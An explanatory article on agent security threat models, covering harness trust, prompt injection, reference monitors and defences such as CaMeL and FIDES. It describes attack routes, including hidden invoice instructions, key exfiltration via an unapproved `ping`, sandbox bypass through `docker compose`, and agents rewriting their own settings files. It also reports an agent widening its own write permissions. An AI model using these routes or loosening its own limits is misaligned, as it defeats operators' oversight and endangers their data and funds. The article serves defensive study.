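# Where the Adversary Sits in Agent Security Threat Models: Trusted and Hostile Harnesses

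## What an agent harness is and what it means to trust it

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it act. On its own, the model only takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the text, carries out the actions that the model's output requests, and holds the passwords and keys those actions need. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines the field by this arrangement, in which a model works on a user's behalf by calling tools in a loop. A tool is any function the harness offers the model, such as searching email or preparing a payment.

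Someone who runs an agent wants to guarantee things like "it cannot pay an account the company has not approved". Such a guarantee holds only if the adversary does not control the components it relies on. A threat model specifies who the adversary is and which components they control, and this set of components is called the adversary placement. In a threat model with a trusted harness, the adversary can influence what the harness processes, such as an incoming email, but not its code, settings or stored policy. If the harness is hostile instead, the adversary controls the harness process and everything that process can read or write.

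Engineers developed much of the vocabulary for this about fifty years ago, for computers shared by many people, some of them possibly malicious. It applies quite well to agents, except where the language model itself has to enforce something.

### One turn of the loop

Take an accounts agent at a company. An employee asks it to deal with the day's invoices, and one email carries an invoice for $4,200 from a supplier. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the ways to attack such systems, describes the agent's cycle as plan, select a tool, execute, update state, repeated until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. Harnesses differ in detail, but one pass for the invoice goes roughly like this:

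1. The harness builds the context. It joins into one text the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the employee's request, descriptions of the tools, the record of earlier steps, and the email with its invoice.
2. The harness calls the model with that text, often over a network, and gets text back.
3. The harness parses the reply and finds a tool call: prepare a payment of $4,200 to such-and-such an account. Nothing has happened in the outside world yet. The call is a piece of text in the right format.
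4. The harness checks permission. It compares the call with a stored policy, say that the account must be on the company's supplier list and the amount under $5,000, and then lets the call through, refuses it or asks a person.
5. The harness runs the tool. It takes the company's banking credential from its store, attaches it to the request and sends the request to the bank.
6. The harness stores the result. The bank's reply joins the record, and the record goes into the context on the next turn.

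The model never needs to hold the banking credential, which the harness uses only at step 5, after the check at step 4. But in a simple design, the check and the credential sit in the same program, under the same account on the same machine. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about coding agents, whose harness can open shells, rewrite files and make network connections under the operator's identity. An adversary who takes over the harness can skip the check and use the credential directly, so some designs treat the harness as hostile and put the deciding check elsewhere.

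### Instructions inside the invoice

The easier attack leaves the harness unchanged. Suppose the invoice contains a line, in white type on a white page, saying that the supplier has changed banks and telling the accounts assistant to pay a different account. At step 1 this line enters the same text as the employee's request. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the model may follow them as if the user had given them. In an early description of the problem, quoted by Hegelich and colleagues, Greshake and colleagues wrote in 2023 that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". The sender of the invoice needs neither an account on the company's systems nor a flaw in the harness's code.

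Christodorescu and colleagues explain that training models to ignore every instruction that arrives as data is too blunt, because agents have to take up new instructions as they work. They learn how to use a tool from its documentation, for example, and one web page may rightly direct them to another. The paper distinguishes injection from useful adjustment by where the triggering text came from and how far it changes the task. It also notes that a model that obeyed no planted instructions could still be influenced, since any output that acts on data must reflect that data. In the invoice case, the amount and account number have to come from the invoice, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss a forged account number on an otherwise ordinary invoice.

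The planted line does damage because the harness acts on a stranger's text with the company's authority. This problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare let a compiler write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write there, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority "stemming from two sources" and "no way to keep them apart".

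The harness is in the same position as the compiler. It gets its credential from the company and the account number from whoever wrote the invoice, and the request at step 5 carries the company's full authority regardless of which text produced it. Hardy adds that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received the licence. An agent that has read invoices harmlessly for a year can likewise become dangerous when someone adds a payment tool.

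Tymshare first patched the system by adding a call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. With capabilities, a user who wanted debugging output would have had to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user without a ticket for the billing file could not have given the compiler one.

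### The check at step 4

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report for the US Air Force, set a standard for the permission check. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed an adversary who was a legitimate user and could write and run their own programs. It proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user or program may do.

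Anderson required any implementation of the reference monitor to be tamper-proof, to always run, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Agents have already broken the rule against tampering. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, which could edit its own settings file. The attacker used a prompt injection in text that Amp read to make it add commands to the list of those that run automatically. This changed the policy and let the attacker's code run on the developer's machine.

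The requirement that the monitor always run later became known as complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", and Hegelich and colleagues still apply this rule to coding agents. Christodorescu and colleagues read it as ruling out any reliance on an earlier approval, because users, trust levels and circumstances change. On that reading, an "always allow" button in a harness violates the requirement.

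Anderson also argued that any programs exempt from the check become "part of the security apparatus" and must themselves be tamper-proof and fully analysable. His example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. The program called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. Treating the operating system as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it contained 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

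The same reasoning applies to a harness with a list of pre-approved commands. Christodorescu and colleagues report that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but let `ping` run without it. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and then `ping` an address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. By exempting `ping` from approval, the designers had made the harness's security depend on it.

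### What "trusted" means

The check at step 4 also depends on the stored supplier list, the code that parses the tool call, and the operating system, which keeps other programs out of the harness's memory. Security engineers call the whole collection the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning the components whose compromise would break the guarantee. Dehghantanha defines it in nearly those words, while Christodorescu and colleagues define it as the code and data whose integrity and confidentiality an attacker cannot affect. The definitions are compatible, since the first gives a way to find which parts belong in the TCB and the second states what one must then assume about each part.

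"Trusted" here means "relied upon". Each trusted component is one more place where a failure breaks the guarantee, so being trusted is, if anything, a liability rather than a mark of quality. Saltzer and Schroeder use a separate word, "certify", for checking that a protection mechanism is accurate, correct and complete, so a designer can trust a component that nobody has certified.

Nor does a component earn certification by surviving attacks. Anderson was blunt about the "tiger teams" of his day, groups hired to break into systems. When a team fails, he wrote, the only thing anyone can say is that the security state of the system is unknown. (He added that no known team had yet failed.)

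Every guarantee is therefore conditional: if certain parts behave as specified, a certain thing cannot happen. For the accounts agent, the guarantee might be that if the harness code, the supplier list, the operating system and the bank's interface all behave as specified, and nobody else has the credential, then no payment goes from this agent to an account off the list. If an adversary gets into the harness, the condition fails and the guarantee no longer applies, though it has not been proved false.

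Anderson attached conditions of this kind to the reference monitor itself. He assumed that the system identifies every user correctly at all times, that locks and guards protect the machine, that communications are secure and that the hardware works. He also warned that someone could plant a trap door in the underlying software, so he wanted cleared people to write the security code in a secure environment. The conditions also go out of date. Christodorescu and colleagues write that an assessment covers a given version of the TCB, a given set of request types and a given policy, and that a change to the TCB or its boundary calls for a new assessment. By that standard, a harness update would require one.

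### Whether the model belongs in the TCB

People who write about agents disagree over whether the model belongs inside the TCB. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights and the system prompt, along with the tool execution layer, credential storage, and the company's own document collections and the software that indexes them. User input, external content and tool output are excluded. Yet in the same section, Dehghantanha calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything runs, and tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The two statements are compatible if the first concerns the weights and prompt as stored files, which must not have been swapped or edited, and the second concerns what an intact model produces when its context contains untrusted content, such as a stranger's invoice.

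Christodorescu and colleagues describe a growing line of system-level work that instead treats the model as untrusted, or at best probabilistic, and relies on isolation and checks around it. Hegelich and colleagues take this approach and hold that a model may propose actions but must never define its own authority.

Much of the disagreement goes away once somebody names the guarantee. Step 4 enforces "No payment goes to an account off the supplier list" even if an adversary dictates every word of the model's output, provided he cannot change the list. "The agent pays each supplier what the company owes" depends on the model reading the invoice correctly, because both of the example's checks still pass if the invoice leads the model to pay the wrong supplier on the list, or to pay $4,900 where the company owes $4,200. The model is therefore in the TCB for that guarantee, whether or not anyone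 has listed it there.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a TCB containing a language model is probabilistic, and that this changes what a guarantee can be. They compare it with the no-execute bit, a hardware marker that stops the processor from running anything in a region of memory as code, whatever an attacker writes there. They ask the reader to imagine building a memory defence on a bit that works only some of the time.

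They give three reasons why the model is a poor substitute. A monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can exploit those failures. Nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy, but engineers can formally verify such properties in traditional systems. And a model works on continuous representations instead of a discrete set of instructions, so an attacker can use optimisation to search for inputs that look benign but cause a violation.

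If each invoice independently has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker who sends 100 gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 invoices, the probability is about 95%. Assuming independence probably understates the risk, because a real attacker studies the attempts that nearly worked and builds on them.

Provable defences start from a stated security assumption, and Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that it is unclear what that assumption could be for AI agents. They think provable defences on a probabilistic trusted computing base may be impossible. "Probabilistic" is perhaps not the best word for the problem, because an operator can turn off random sampling. The same context should then give the same output each time, and an attacker needs to find only one input that works. Security arguments can also tolerate some chance. Cryptographers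 accept that somebody might guess a key because they can calculate how unlikely that is, and they base the rest of the argument on the hardness of a mathematical problem. Agents lack anything comparable. They also sometimes game the objective they have been set, so a monitor built from one might evade the policy with no attacker present.

In practice, a guarantee that relies on the model behaving well can only be a rate, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. A guarantee that the agent cannot do something has to come from another component. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend using deterministic information from outside the model to settle its decisions, and cite SkillFence, a system that used a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. For the accounts agent, the supplier list can provide this information, as long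 as no email can change it.

Hegelich and colleagues measured the difference by comparing several guards for coding agents on 252 test cases, including a language model acting as judge and a deterministic monitor of their own design. The judge blocked every attack but also refused 98.3% of the legitimate work. The deterministic monitor refused no legitimate work and blocked 93.9% of attacks on cases the researchers had not fitted it to, rising to 100% after an audit. The judge was a small model running locally, so the result is weak evidence of how a stronger one would perform. Deterministic monitors can also miss attacks, as this one did before the audit, but engineers can look for the holes in the code and close them one by one, which is much harder to do with a model's weights.

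## Working out which components an adversary controls

The sender of a malicious invoice starts with control of one email. The attack rarely ends there, because a component the adversary controls can often change another, which can change a third. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agent harnesses, assumes an adversary who can take over any outside channel but cannot "directly" change the model's weights or the harness's code. The word "directly" matters because if one of the agent's tools can write to the folder that holds the harness's code, the author of a web page can modify the harness in two or three steps.

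A guarantee has to hold against everything the adversary can end up controlling. Working that out takes a list of components and some patience.

### The procedure

The first step is to list the components. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes an agent's behaviour as a function of the model's weights, the current input, the environment (retrieved documents, for example), the stored memory, and the state and policy of the harness. This list is a reasonable start but usually too coarse. The harness's program, settings file and credentials may have different permissions, and an adversary might get one without the others, so each should be listed separately.

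The analyst then marks the components the adversary controls at the start, along with every other component that a marked one can rewrite or impersonate without a check. Newly marked components may be able to rewrite or impersonate others, so the analyst repeats this until a full pass adds nothing.

A few symbols make the later arguments shorter. They are not standard in the field. They adapt the set Reach(A), which Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, a study of human approval, define as everything a compromised agent controls. Here A is a starting set, chosen afresh for each adversary:

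- A is the set of components the adversary controls at the start.
- R(A) is the set the adversary controls after all the additions.
- T(G) is the set of components that a guarantee G needs honest, meaning outside the adversary's control.

Write S₀ = A. Each pass turns the current set Sₖ into Sₖ₊₁ by adding every component y for which some x in Sₖ can rewrite or impersonate y, and no component outside Sₖ checks the attempt. R(A) is the set at which this stops growing. With n components it stops within n passes, since every pass except the last adds at least one. The condition on the guarantee is then:

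G applies only if R(A) ∩ T(G) = ∅.

The guarantee holds only if the adversary's final set of controlled components includes none of the components the guarantee depends on. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a component the adversary doesn't control can still contain a bug.

Only checks outside Sₖ count, because a component the adversary already controls can't be relied on to stop it. A step that fails on one pass may therefore succeed on a later one, once the adversary controls the component that performed the check.

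### The accounts agent, worked twice

Suppose the accounts agent has a tool that reads the mailbox, a tool that prepares payments, and a shell tool that runs commands to convert unusual invoice formats. The shell runs under its own user account and can write only to a scratch folder, whose files other user accounts can read. The settings file gives the location of the supplier list and names a helper program that the harness runs at startup.

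The guarantee G is that this agent makes no payments to accounts that are not on the supplier list. T(G) contains the harness process, the settings file, the supplier list, the banking credential, the operating system and the bank's interface. The starting set A contains only the malicious email.

When the settings file is protected, the harness copies the email into the context, so the context joins R(A). The model reads the context and may follow the email's instructions, so its output joins too. Its weights do not, because nothing has altered the file that stores them. The harness passes on shell commands without inspecting them, because the operating system confines the shell, so the shell also joins. Nothing else does, because the operating system blocks the shell from writing to the settings file or reading the credential, and the harness rejects any payment to an unlisted account that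 the model's output requests. R(A) shares no member with T(G), so G applies.

Treating the model's output as fully controlled by the adversary is pessimistic, because many injections fail, but it is the right assumption when the aim is a security guarantee rather than an estimate of how often attacks succeed. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a study of agent frameworks, also assumes that the injection works and examines whether the framework then executes what the model proposes.

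Now suppose someone tired of adjusting the settings by hand changes one file permission so that the shell can write to the settings file. The email and the tools are the same as before.

This time the shell writes a new helper program to the scratch folder and changes the settings to name it instead of the original. When the harness next starts, it runs the new program under the harness's own account. That gives the program enough authority to replace the harness's code, so the harness process joins R(A). The new settings also point to a different supplier list, which the harness uses in place of the real one. This is impersonation, because the original list is intact but nothing reads it any more. The harness process can read the credential, so the credential also joins R(A). The adversary can now send $4,200 to any account the bank will pay.

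| Component | In R(A), settings protected | In R(A), shell can write settings | In T(G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious email | yes (start) | yes (start) | no |
| Context | yes | yes | no |
| Model's output | yes | yes | no |
| Shell | yes | yes | no |
| Settings file | no | yes | yes |
| Supplier list | no | yes | yes |
| Harness process | no | yes | yes |
| Banking credential | no | yes | yes |
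| Model's weights | no | no | no |
| Operating system | no | no | yes |
| Bank's interface | no | no | yes |

When the settings are writable, four of the six components in T(G) fall into R(A). The operating system and the bank's interface remain outside it, but this does not protect G, which depends on all six. A reviewer comparing the two agents' architecture diagrams would probably see the same components and the same adversary.

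The result also depends on the guarantee. For "The agent pays each supplier what the company owes", T(G) includes the email, the context and the model's output, so the guarantee fails even when the settings are protected.

### When an agent can rewrite its own policy

The writable settings file is an example of what Hegelich and colleagues call self-tampering. They write that an agent that can rewrite its policy files or unload its guards "has already escaped mediation". This applies even to an agent that has never touched the file, because R(A) records what the adversary is able to do, and a check does not restrain an adversary who can switch it off. Their design puts the deciding monitor where no agent can rewrite it.

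*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that an ordinary injection causes one unauthorised action, while an injection that makes the agent extend itself widens what the agent may do for the rest of the session. The running agent then no longer matches the identity and scope that somebody approved.

An agent can loosen its own restrictions without an attacker's involvement. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) studies Dispach, an agent runtime (meaning the whole harness, with its tools, memory, schedules and message channels) that gives each agent a tool for editing its own configuration. A user asked one agent to create a file in a folder where the agent had no permission to write. The agent added the folder to its list of writable locations and created the file.

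The experiments help show whether an obvious, easy measure should count as a check: an instruction in the system prompt telling the model to leave its limits alone. With no protection, the model gpt-5.6-luna saved a change to one of six protected settings in 25 of 72 cases. A prompt that listed the six settings by name cut saved changes from 17 of 36 cases to none on requests that used those names. On requests that only described a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, it made no measurable difference (10 of 36 with the prompt, 8 of 36 without). A prompt that described the forbidden effects showed the opposite pattern, working better on requests that described a goal than on those that named the settings. With both prompts, the model still saved a change in 4 of 36 cases.

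Hossain and Mahmud used six wordings of each kind of request and mostly one model, so their exact rates should not be applied to other agents. But the prompts failed when the wording of the request changed, and an attacker chooses the wording. In the procedure, therefore, a prohibition in the prompt does not keep a component out of R(A).

Hossain and Mahmud built a refusal into the configuration tool's code, and it blocked every protected change that models attempted through the tool. Models attempted one in 65 of 167 cases and saved none. However, the refusal covers only that tool. As the paper acknowledges, an agent with a shell can rewrite the same configuration file directly, and the refusal permits the agent to switch on the shell. A message could therefore lead the agent to turn on the shell and then use it to change the limits, with neither step blocked. The change took effect at the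 next start in the version they measured, but can take effect within the same session in the later public release. The procedure treats both versions the same way, because a restart only delays the adversary.

Deployed products have the same structure. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a sandbox, off by default, in which the operating system limits what shell commands can reach. Inside it, a command can normally write only to the working directory, a temporary folder and any directories the user has added. One option removes the file limits but keeps the network limits. The documentation warns that, with this option on, a command that runs without approval can write to the user's settings file and widen its own access on the next run. Claude Code ignores the option when it is set in a project's own settings files, so a downloaded project cannot use it to remove the file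 limits.

The sandbox covers only shell commands, while Claude Code's built-in file tools follow permission rules. A University of Vermont guide explains that the Claude Code process itself enforces those rules, and warns that a control on one path to a file does not automatically cover the other. A settings file that both the shell and the editing tool can reach therefore needs two checks, enforced by different components.

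Some attack paths combine steps that look harmless separately. For example, a user can exempt a command such as `docker compose` from the sandbox because it does not work inside. But `docker compose` acts on a file in the working directory, so the agent can write that file and then have the command act on it outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns about this. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent can write outside its directory would miss this path, because the agent only needs to write inside it.

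Another option is to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, which also restricts the file tools, as Anthropic notes in its comparison of the approaches. This protects the host but does not by itself protect the harness from its own shell, since both are inside the same boundary, along with any settings file kept there.

### Larger reach, fewer guarantees

Giving the adversary more components to start with can only remove guarantees. Suppose a starting set B contains every member of A. Starting from B introduces no new checks, so the adversary can still add anything it could add from A. R(A) therefore lies inside R(B), and if R(B) misses T(G), so does R(A). Adding a path between components, such as the write permission in the example, can also only remove guarantees.

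*Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) relies on the corresponding property of cryptographic protocols, where assuming more trust can never make a security goal fail. A designer who shows that a security goal holds against an adversary controlling a large set of components has also shown that it holds when the adversary controls any subset of them.

Filling in T(G) is the harder half of the work. One way to do it is to ask, for each component, what fails if the adversary controls it. *SecureClaw* (2026) does this in a table. If the adversary controls the gateway, the separate service through which the agent's reads pass, what the agent reads is no longer confidential. If the adversary controls the agent's runtime, the main guarantees are meant to hold, except for information that the policy deliberately releases. *AID-Guard* (2026), which authorises actions that people delegate to agents,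 also separates its trusted parts by role. Someone who steals its confirmation key can fake the user's presence but cannot forge the root authorisation.

T(G) can also be too large. Mittal and Thakkar calculated the smallest sufficient sets of assumptions for 18 goals across ten protocols and their variants. In their model of a repaired version of PKINIT, part of the Kerberos login system, they found that the client could authenticate the server without one of the stated assumptions. An oversized T(G) is safe, but it leads a designer to reject guarantees that hold.

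A guarantee does not always have a single smallest T(G). In one of Mittal and Thakkar's examples, a party answers a challenge by encrypting it under one shared key and then again under another. A forger needs both keys, so the goal holds if the challenge is fresh and either key stays secret. This gives two sufficient sets, neither weaker than the other.

The accounts agent could have the same redundancy. Suppose the bank keeps its own list of approved payees and refuses payments to anyone else. G then holds if the harness, its files and the credential are all honest, or if the bank's list is. Both cases also require an honest bank interface. G applies as long as R(A) contains nothing from at least one of these two sets, and the writable settings file no longer defeats it. The redundancy fails if the agent's banking credential can edit the bank's list, because the list then enters R(A) one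 pass after the credential does.

### The usual placements

Most threat models for agents start the adversary in one of seven places:

- Content: the adversary writes something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool's result, and controls no code.
- Extension: the adversary supplies a plugin, skill or tool server that somebody adds to the harness.
- Stored state: the adversary can change the memory, settings or other files that the agent keeps between runs.
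- Model connection: the adversary sits between the harness and the model, for instance by running a proxy that relays requests.
- Model: the adversary has altered the weights or controls the provider that runs them.
- Harness process: the adversary controls the running harness, which makes it a hostile harness.
- Host: the adversary controls the operating system of the machine the harness runs on.

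These name the starting set A, and a real attack may pass through several of them, as attacks through extensions and memory have done. The outcome alone may not show where the attack started. Matsuoka notes that a backdoor in the weights, a planted memory, a malicious plugin and a transient injection can all leave the same record of tool calls, although each requires different evidence and a different repair.

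*Taming OpenClaw* (2026), an analysis of the OpenClaw agent, separates an attacker who supplies content from one who distributes a doctored plugin, because the plugin may run code or intercept calls during startup. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) holds the model and harness fixed and gives the adversary one input channel or stored artifact at a time, such as a web page, a contaminated memory or a skill. It does not evaluate how the memory became contaminated, so it counts the memory as adversary-controlled without showing that the adversary can reach it.

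In *MemLineage* (2026), the adversary can put entries into memory only along routes the agent already permits, for example when the model summarises a malicious page and saves the summary. Memory there belongs to R(A), not to A. In *ElephantAgent* (2026), the adversary may have direct access to the storage and can restore an old but genuine copy. The paper's example is a project file that records which security-review service an organisation has authorised. After the organisation revokes that authorisation, the adversary restores the earlier file. A defence that looks for malicious text would miss this, because the restored text was legitimate when it was written. Although both papers defend an agent's memory, their defences are not interchangeable.

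The phrase "fully adversarial agent" covers different components in different papers. *Kairos* (2026), a system that checks an agent's outside effects, treats the agent's model, tools, memory and child processes as untrusted. It trusts the host and assumes that the model provider does not collude with the attacker. Kodathala and colleagues count the host as part of the agent, so the host is hostile too. A guarantee enforced by another program on the same machine can therefore hold only in the first setting.

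The seven placements can't all be ranked in a single order of strength. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses something like such a ranking, with an axis that runs from an external attacker through a partly trusted user to a supply-chain attacker. This works for cataloguing attacks, but its supply-chain category includes compromised models, tools and frameworks, and some of these can't be ranked against each other.

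A malicious extension and a malicious model proxy break different guarantees for an accounts agent without a shell. Suppose the extension is a currency converter that runs as a separate program and can write to the folder holding the company's ledger. It can edit the ledger directly, so the harness is no longer the only component that changes it. The extension can also plant text for the model to read, but it cannot write the reply, so every reply the harness acts on still comes from the chosen model. The proxy relays every request to the model and every reply, so it can forge replies and break that second guarantee. Its forged replies still have to pass the harness's checks, though, and only the harness can change the ledger. So neither adversary's R(A) contains the other's.

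That depends on how the harness loads extensions. If the converter runs inside the harness process, it can redirect the model connection or replace the replies as they arrive. Its R(A) then includes everything the proxy could reach, and the extension is the stronger adversary.

Research on wireless networks has long used the same ordering. *Secure Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks* (2008) calls adversary A weaker than adversary B if B can do everything A can, in every setting and for every protocol. One of its adversary models was the strongest, so a proof of security against it covered them all. For the accounts agent, the candidate for strongest adversary is one who controls the host, since that adversary can do whatever the extension or the proxy can do. But many guarantees about the agent fail when the host is hostile, and for those the designer has to run the procedure separately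 for the extension and for the proxy.

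## Guarantees that depend on a trusted harness

If the adversary can write an email that the agent reads but controls no code, the harness remains trustworthy and can enforce rules on a model that may be following the invoice's instructions. The supplier-list check is one such rule. A company can list the accounts it pays, so the check works, but nobody can list every sentence an agent may put in a reply or every amount a supplier may bill. The strongest defences against prompt injection therefore control which text can influence which action, and they rely on the harness to track that influence.

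### CaMeL on the invoice

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the agent's work between two models. It follows a pattern that Willison described in 2023 and that, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, keeps untrusted data out of the context of the model that plans. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list the main parts. On the invoice they would work roughly like this:

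1. A planner model reads the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch the email, get the supplier's name and the amount from it, look up that supplier's account, prepare the payment. The plan is complete before anything opens the email.
2. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the invoice and fills in a form with two fields, name and amount. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It attaches to each value a label that records where the value came from and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. (CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but they are not the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder meant.)
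4. Before each tool call, a policy function written for that tool examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

The white-on-white line about a new bank account reaches only the quarantined model. That model may well follow it, but it has no tool to call and no field for an account number. If the form had such a field, the attacker's number would arrive labelled as coming from the email, and a policy that accepts account numbers only from the supplier list would block the payment. Dongol (2026) makes the general point in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that an injection in this pattern cannot add a call. It can only give the plan a wrong answer to use.

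The company can still lose money through a wrong amount or a wrong supplier from the list, as with the supplier-list check alone. The labels would be accurate in both cases, and the policy cannot require a trusted amount when the amount appears only in the invoice. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL by default refuses any call whose arguments contain untrusted data, directly or indirectly, which would also block the legitimate payment. The company therefore has to write an exception for the name and the amount, and the attacker can use whatever that exception permits.

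Labels can also miss information that travels through a decision. Suppose the plan gives the quarantined model the ledger and a supplier's email, asks whether the supplier's invoice is overdue, and replies "yes" or "no". Both words are constants in the plan, so their labels are harmless. An injection could make the quarantined model answer "yes" exactly when a competitor's balance exceeds $10,000, so each such email would reveal one bit of the ledger. Dongol proves that a leak of this kind exists in a model of CaMeL's NORMAL mode, where labels follow data but not branches. CaMeL's STRICT mode, which the proofs do not cover, aims to close this channel by also labeling values with the conditions that led to them. Tallam and Miller identify other channels, including loops whose length depends on a secret, errors that occur only for some secrets, and timing.

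The usual benchmark for these defences is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack), with malicious instructions planted in the data. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's completion rate as 67%. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, later retested CaMeL with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 76.3% of the tasks, while an agent with no defence completed 88.7%. The attack success rate (ASR) was 1.1% with CaMeL and 17.0% with no defence. CaMeL's completion rate depends partly on the model it is used with.

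In the same rerun, CaMeL had an attack success rate of 13.8% on part of another benchmark, ASB, which adds the attacker's tools to the agent's set. An attacker who supplies a tool has a different position in the system from one who supplies an email, so the higher rate may reflect that position as much as any weakness in CaMeL's design.

### Labels that travel with the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built FIDES, which also labels data but lets the planner choose its next step as it goes, as an ordinary agent does. Each piece of data has an integrity label, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people who may read it. When the harness combines data, it combines the labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔:

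- Integrity: T ⊔ T = T, while T ⊔ U = U and U ⊔ U = U.
- Confidentiality: R₁ ⊔ R₂ = R₁ ∩ R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are sets of permitted readers.

One untrusted input makes the result untrusted, and a person may read the result only if they may read every input. If the finance team and the supplier may read the invoice, and the finance team and the auditor may read the ledger, only the finance team may read a summary of both. The harness gives a model's reply the join of the labels on everything in its context, because it cannot tell precisely which parts of the context the model used.

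Two policies then use the labels. The first allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows a call that sends data only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers. The second policy alone does not stop an injection, as Costa and colleagues note, but it limits what data the injection can leak.

Applying the first policy directly to the accounts agent would stop all its work. Once the agent reads the email, its context is untrusted, and the harness blocks every later payment, legitimate or not. Costa and colleagues found that a basic planner using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks without policy checks and 37.5% with them.

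FIDES tries to keep the planner's context clean. When a tool returns something that would change the context's label, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and the harness fills in the value. The decision to call the tool then stays trusted even if the argument is untrusted. A less strict policy could, for example, require a message's recipient to be trusted but let its text come from a web page.

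When the planner needs to know what a variable contains, it can ask a quarantined model. The harness can restrict the answer to a fixed type, and that type becomes part of the label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, and free text has no such limit. A policy may let low-capacity answers influence consequential calls, because an attacker can do little with one bit.

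The accounts agent could use a restricted answer for the supplier's account. If the supplier list holds 64 accounts and the quarantined model has to choose one, the invoice contributes at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Its sender might get the wrong supplier paid but could not introduce a new account. But the bits add up across answers, so a planner that acts on ten yes-or-no answers about an invoice lets the sender choose among as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 courses of action. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their benchmark tests because most of the tasks did not need them.

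With the policies on, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, 15 points more than the basic planner under the same checks. Many of the failures were by design, because some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity policy forbids. In the travel tasks, FIDES's completion rate rose from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with o1, a reasoning model that made better use of the variables.

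Costa and colleagues report that no attack in AgentDojo succeeded against FIDES with the policies on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, which they reclassified after inspection. Across all the planners, the reclassified cases included attacks that the harness had blocked, but also messages that the policy allowed and attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's course of action. The result therefore means that no attack broke the policies. If a policy accepts amounts from invoices, an invoice that misleads the agent about the amount would not count as a success either. Some of CaMeL's 1.1% may be similar cases.

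The formal confidentiality guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers direct data flows but not what an attacker can infer from which call the agent makes. CaMeL's NORMAL mode has the same gap. Costa and colleagues accept the gap because they think closing it would essentially mean banning any call with publicly visible effects once the agent has read something secret.

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

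They choose not to enforce noninterference, a stronger property which requires that nothing the attacker sees depends on a secret. Dongol argues that noninterference is the wrong standard for agents because useful agents disclose some information on purpose. For example, an assistant that uses its owner's calendar to answer meeting requests violates noninterference even when nobody is attacking it. The usual remedy is to specify what the agent may release for each task, but Dongol proposes a comparison instead.

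The comparison is with a reference agent. It has the same plan and the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content. Two runs of an agent leak a pair of secrets (s₁, s₂) if the secret is s₁ in one run and s₂ in the other, the attacker does the same thing in both, and the attacker sees something different. The definition is then:

An agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs leak a pair (s₁, s₂), two runs of the reference agent also leak that pair. Each reference run must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the agent run it matches.

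The attacker may send the reference agent a different email, so the injection "send your calendar" does not count against the assistant, because an honest meeting request would have obtained the same calendar from the reference agent. The injection "also include the reset code" does count, because no email makes the reference agent send that code.

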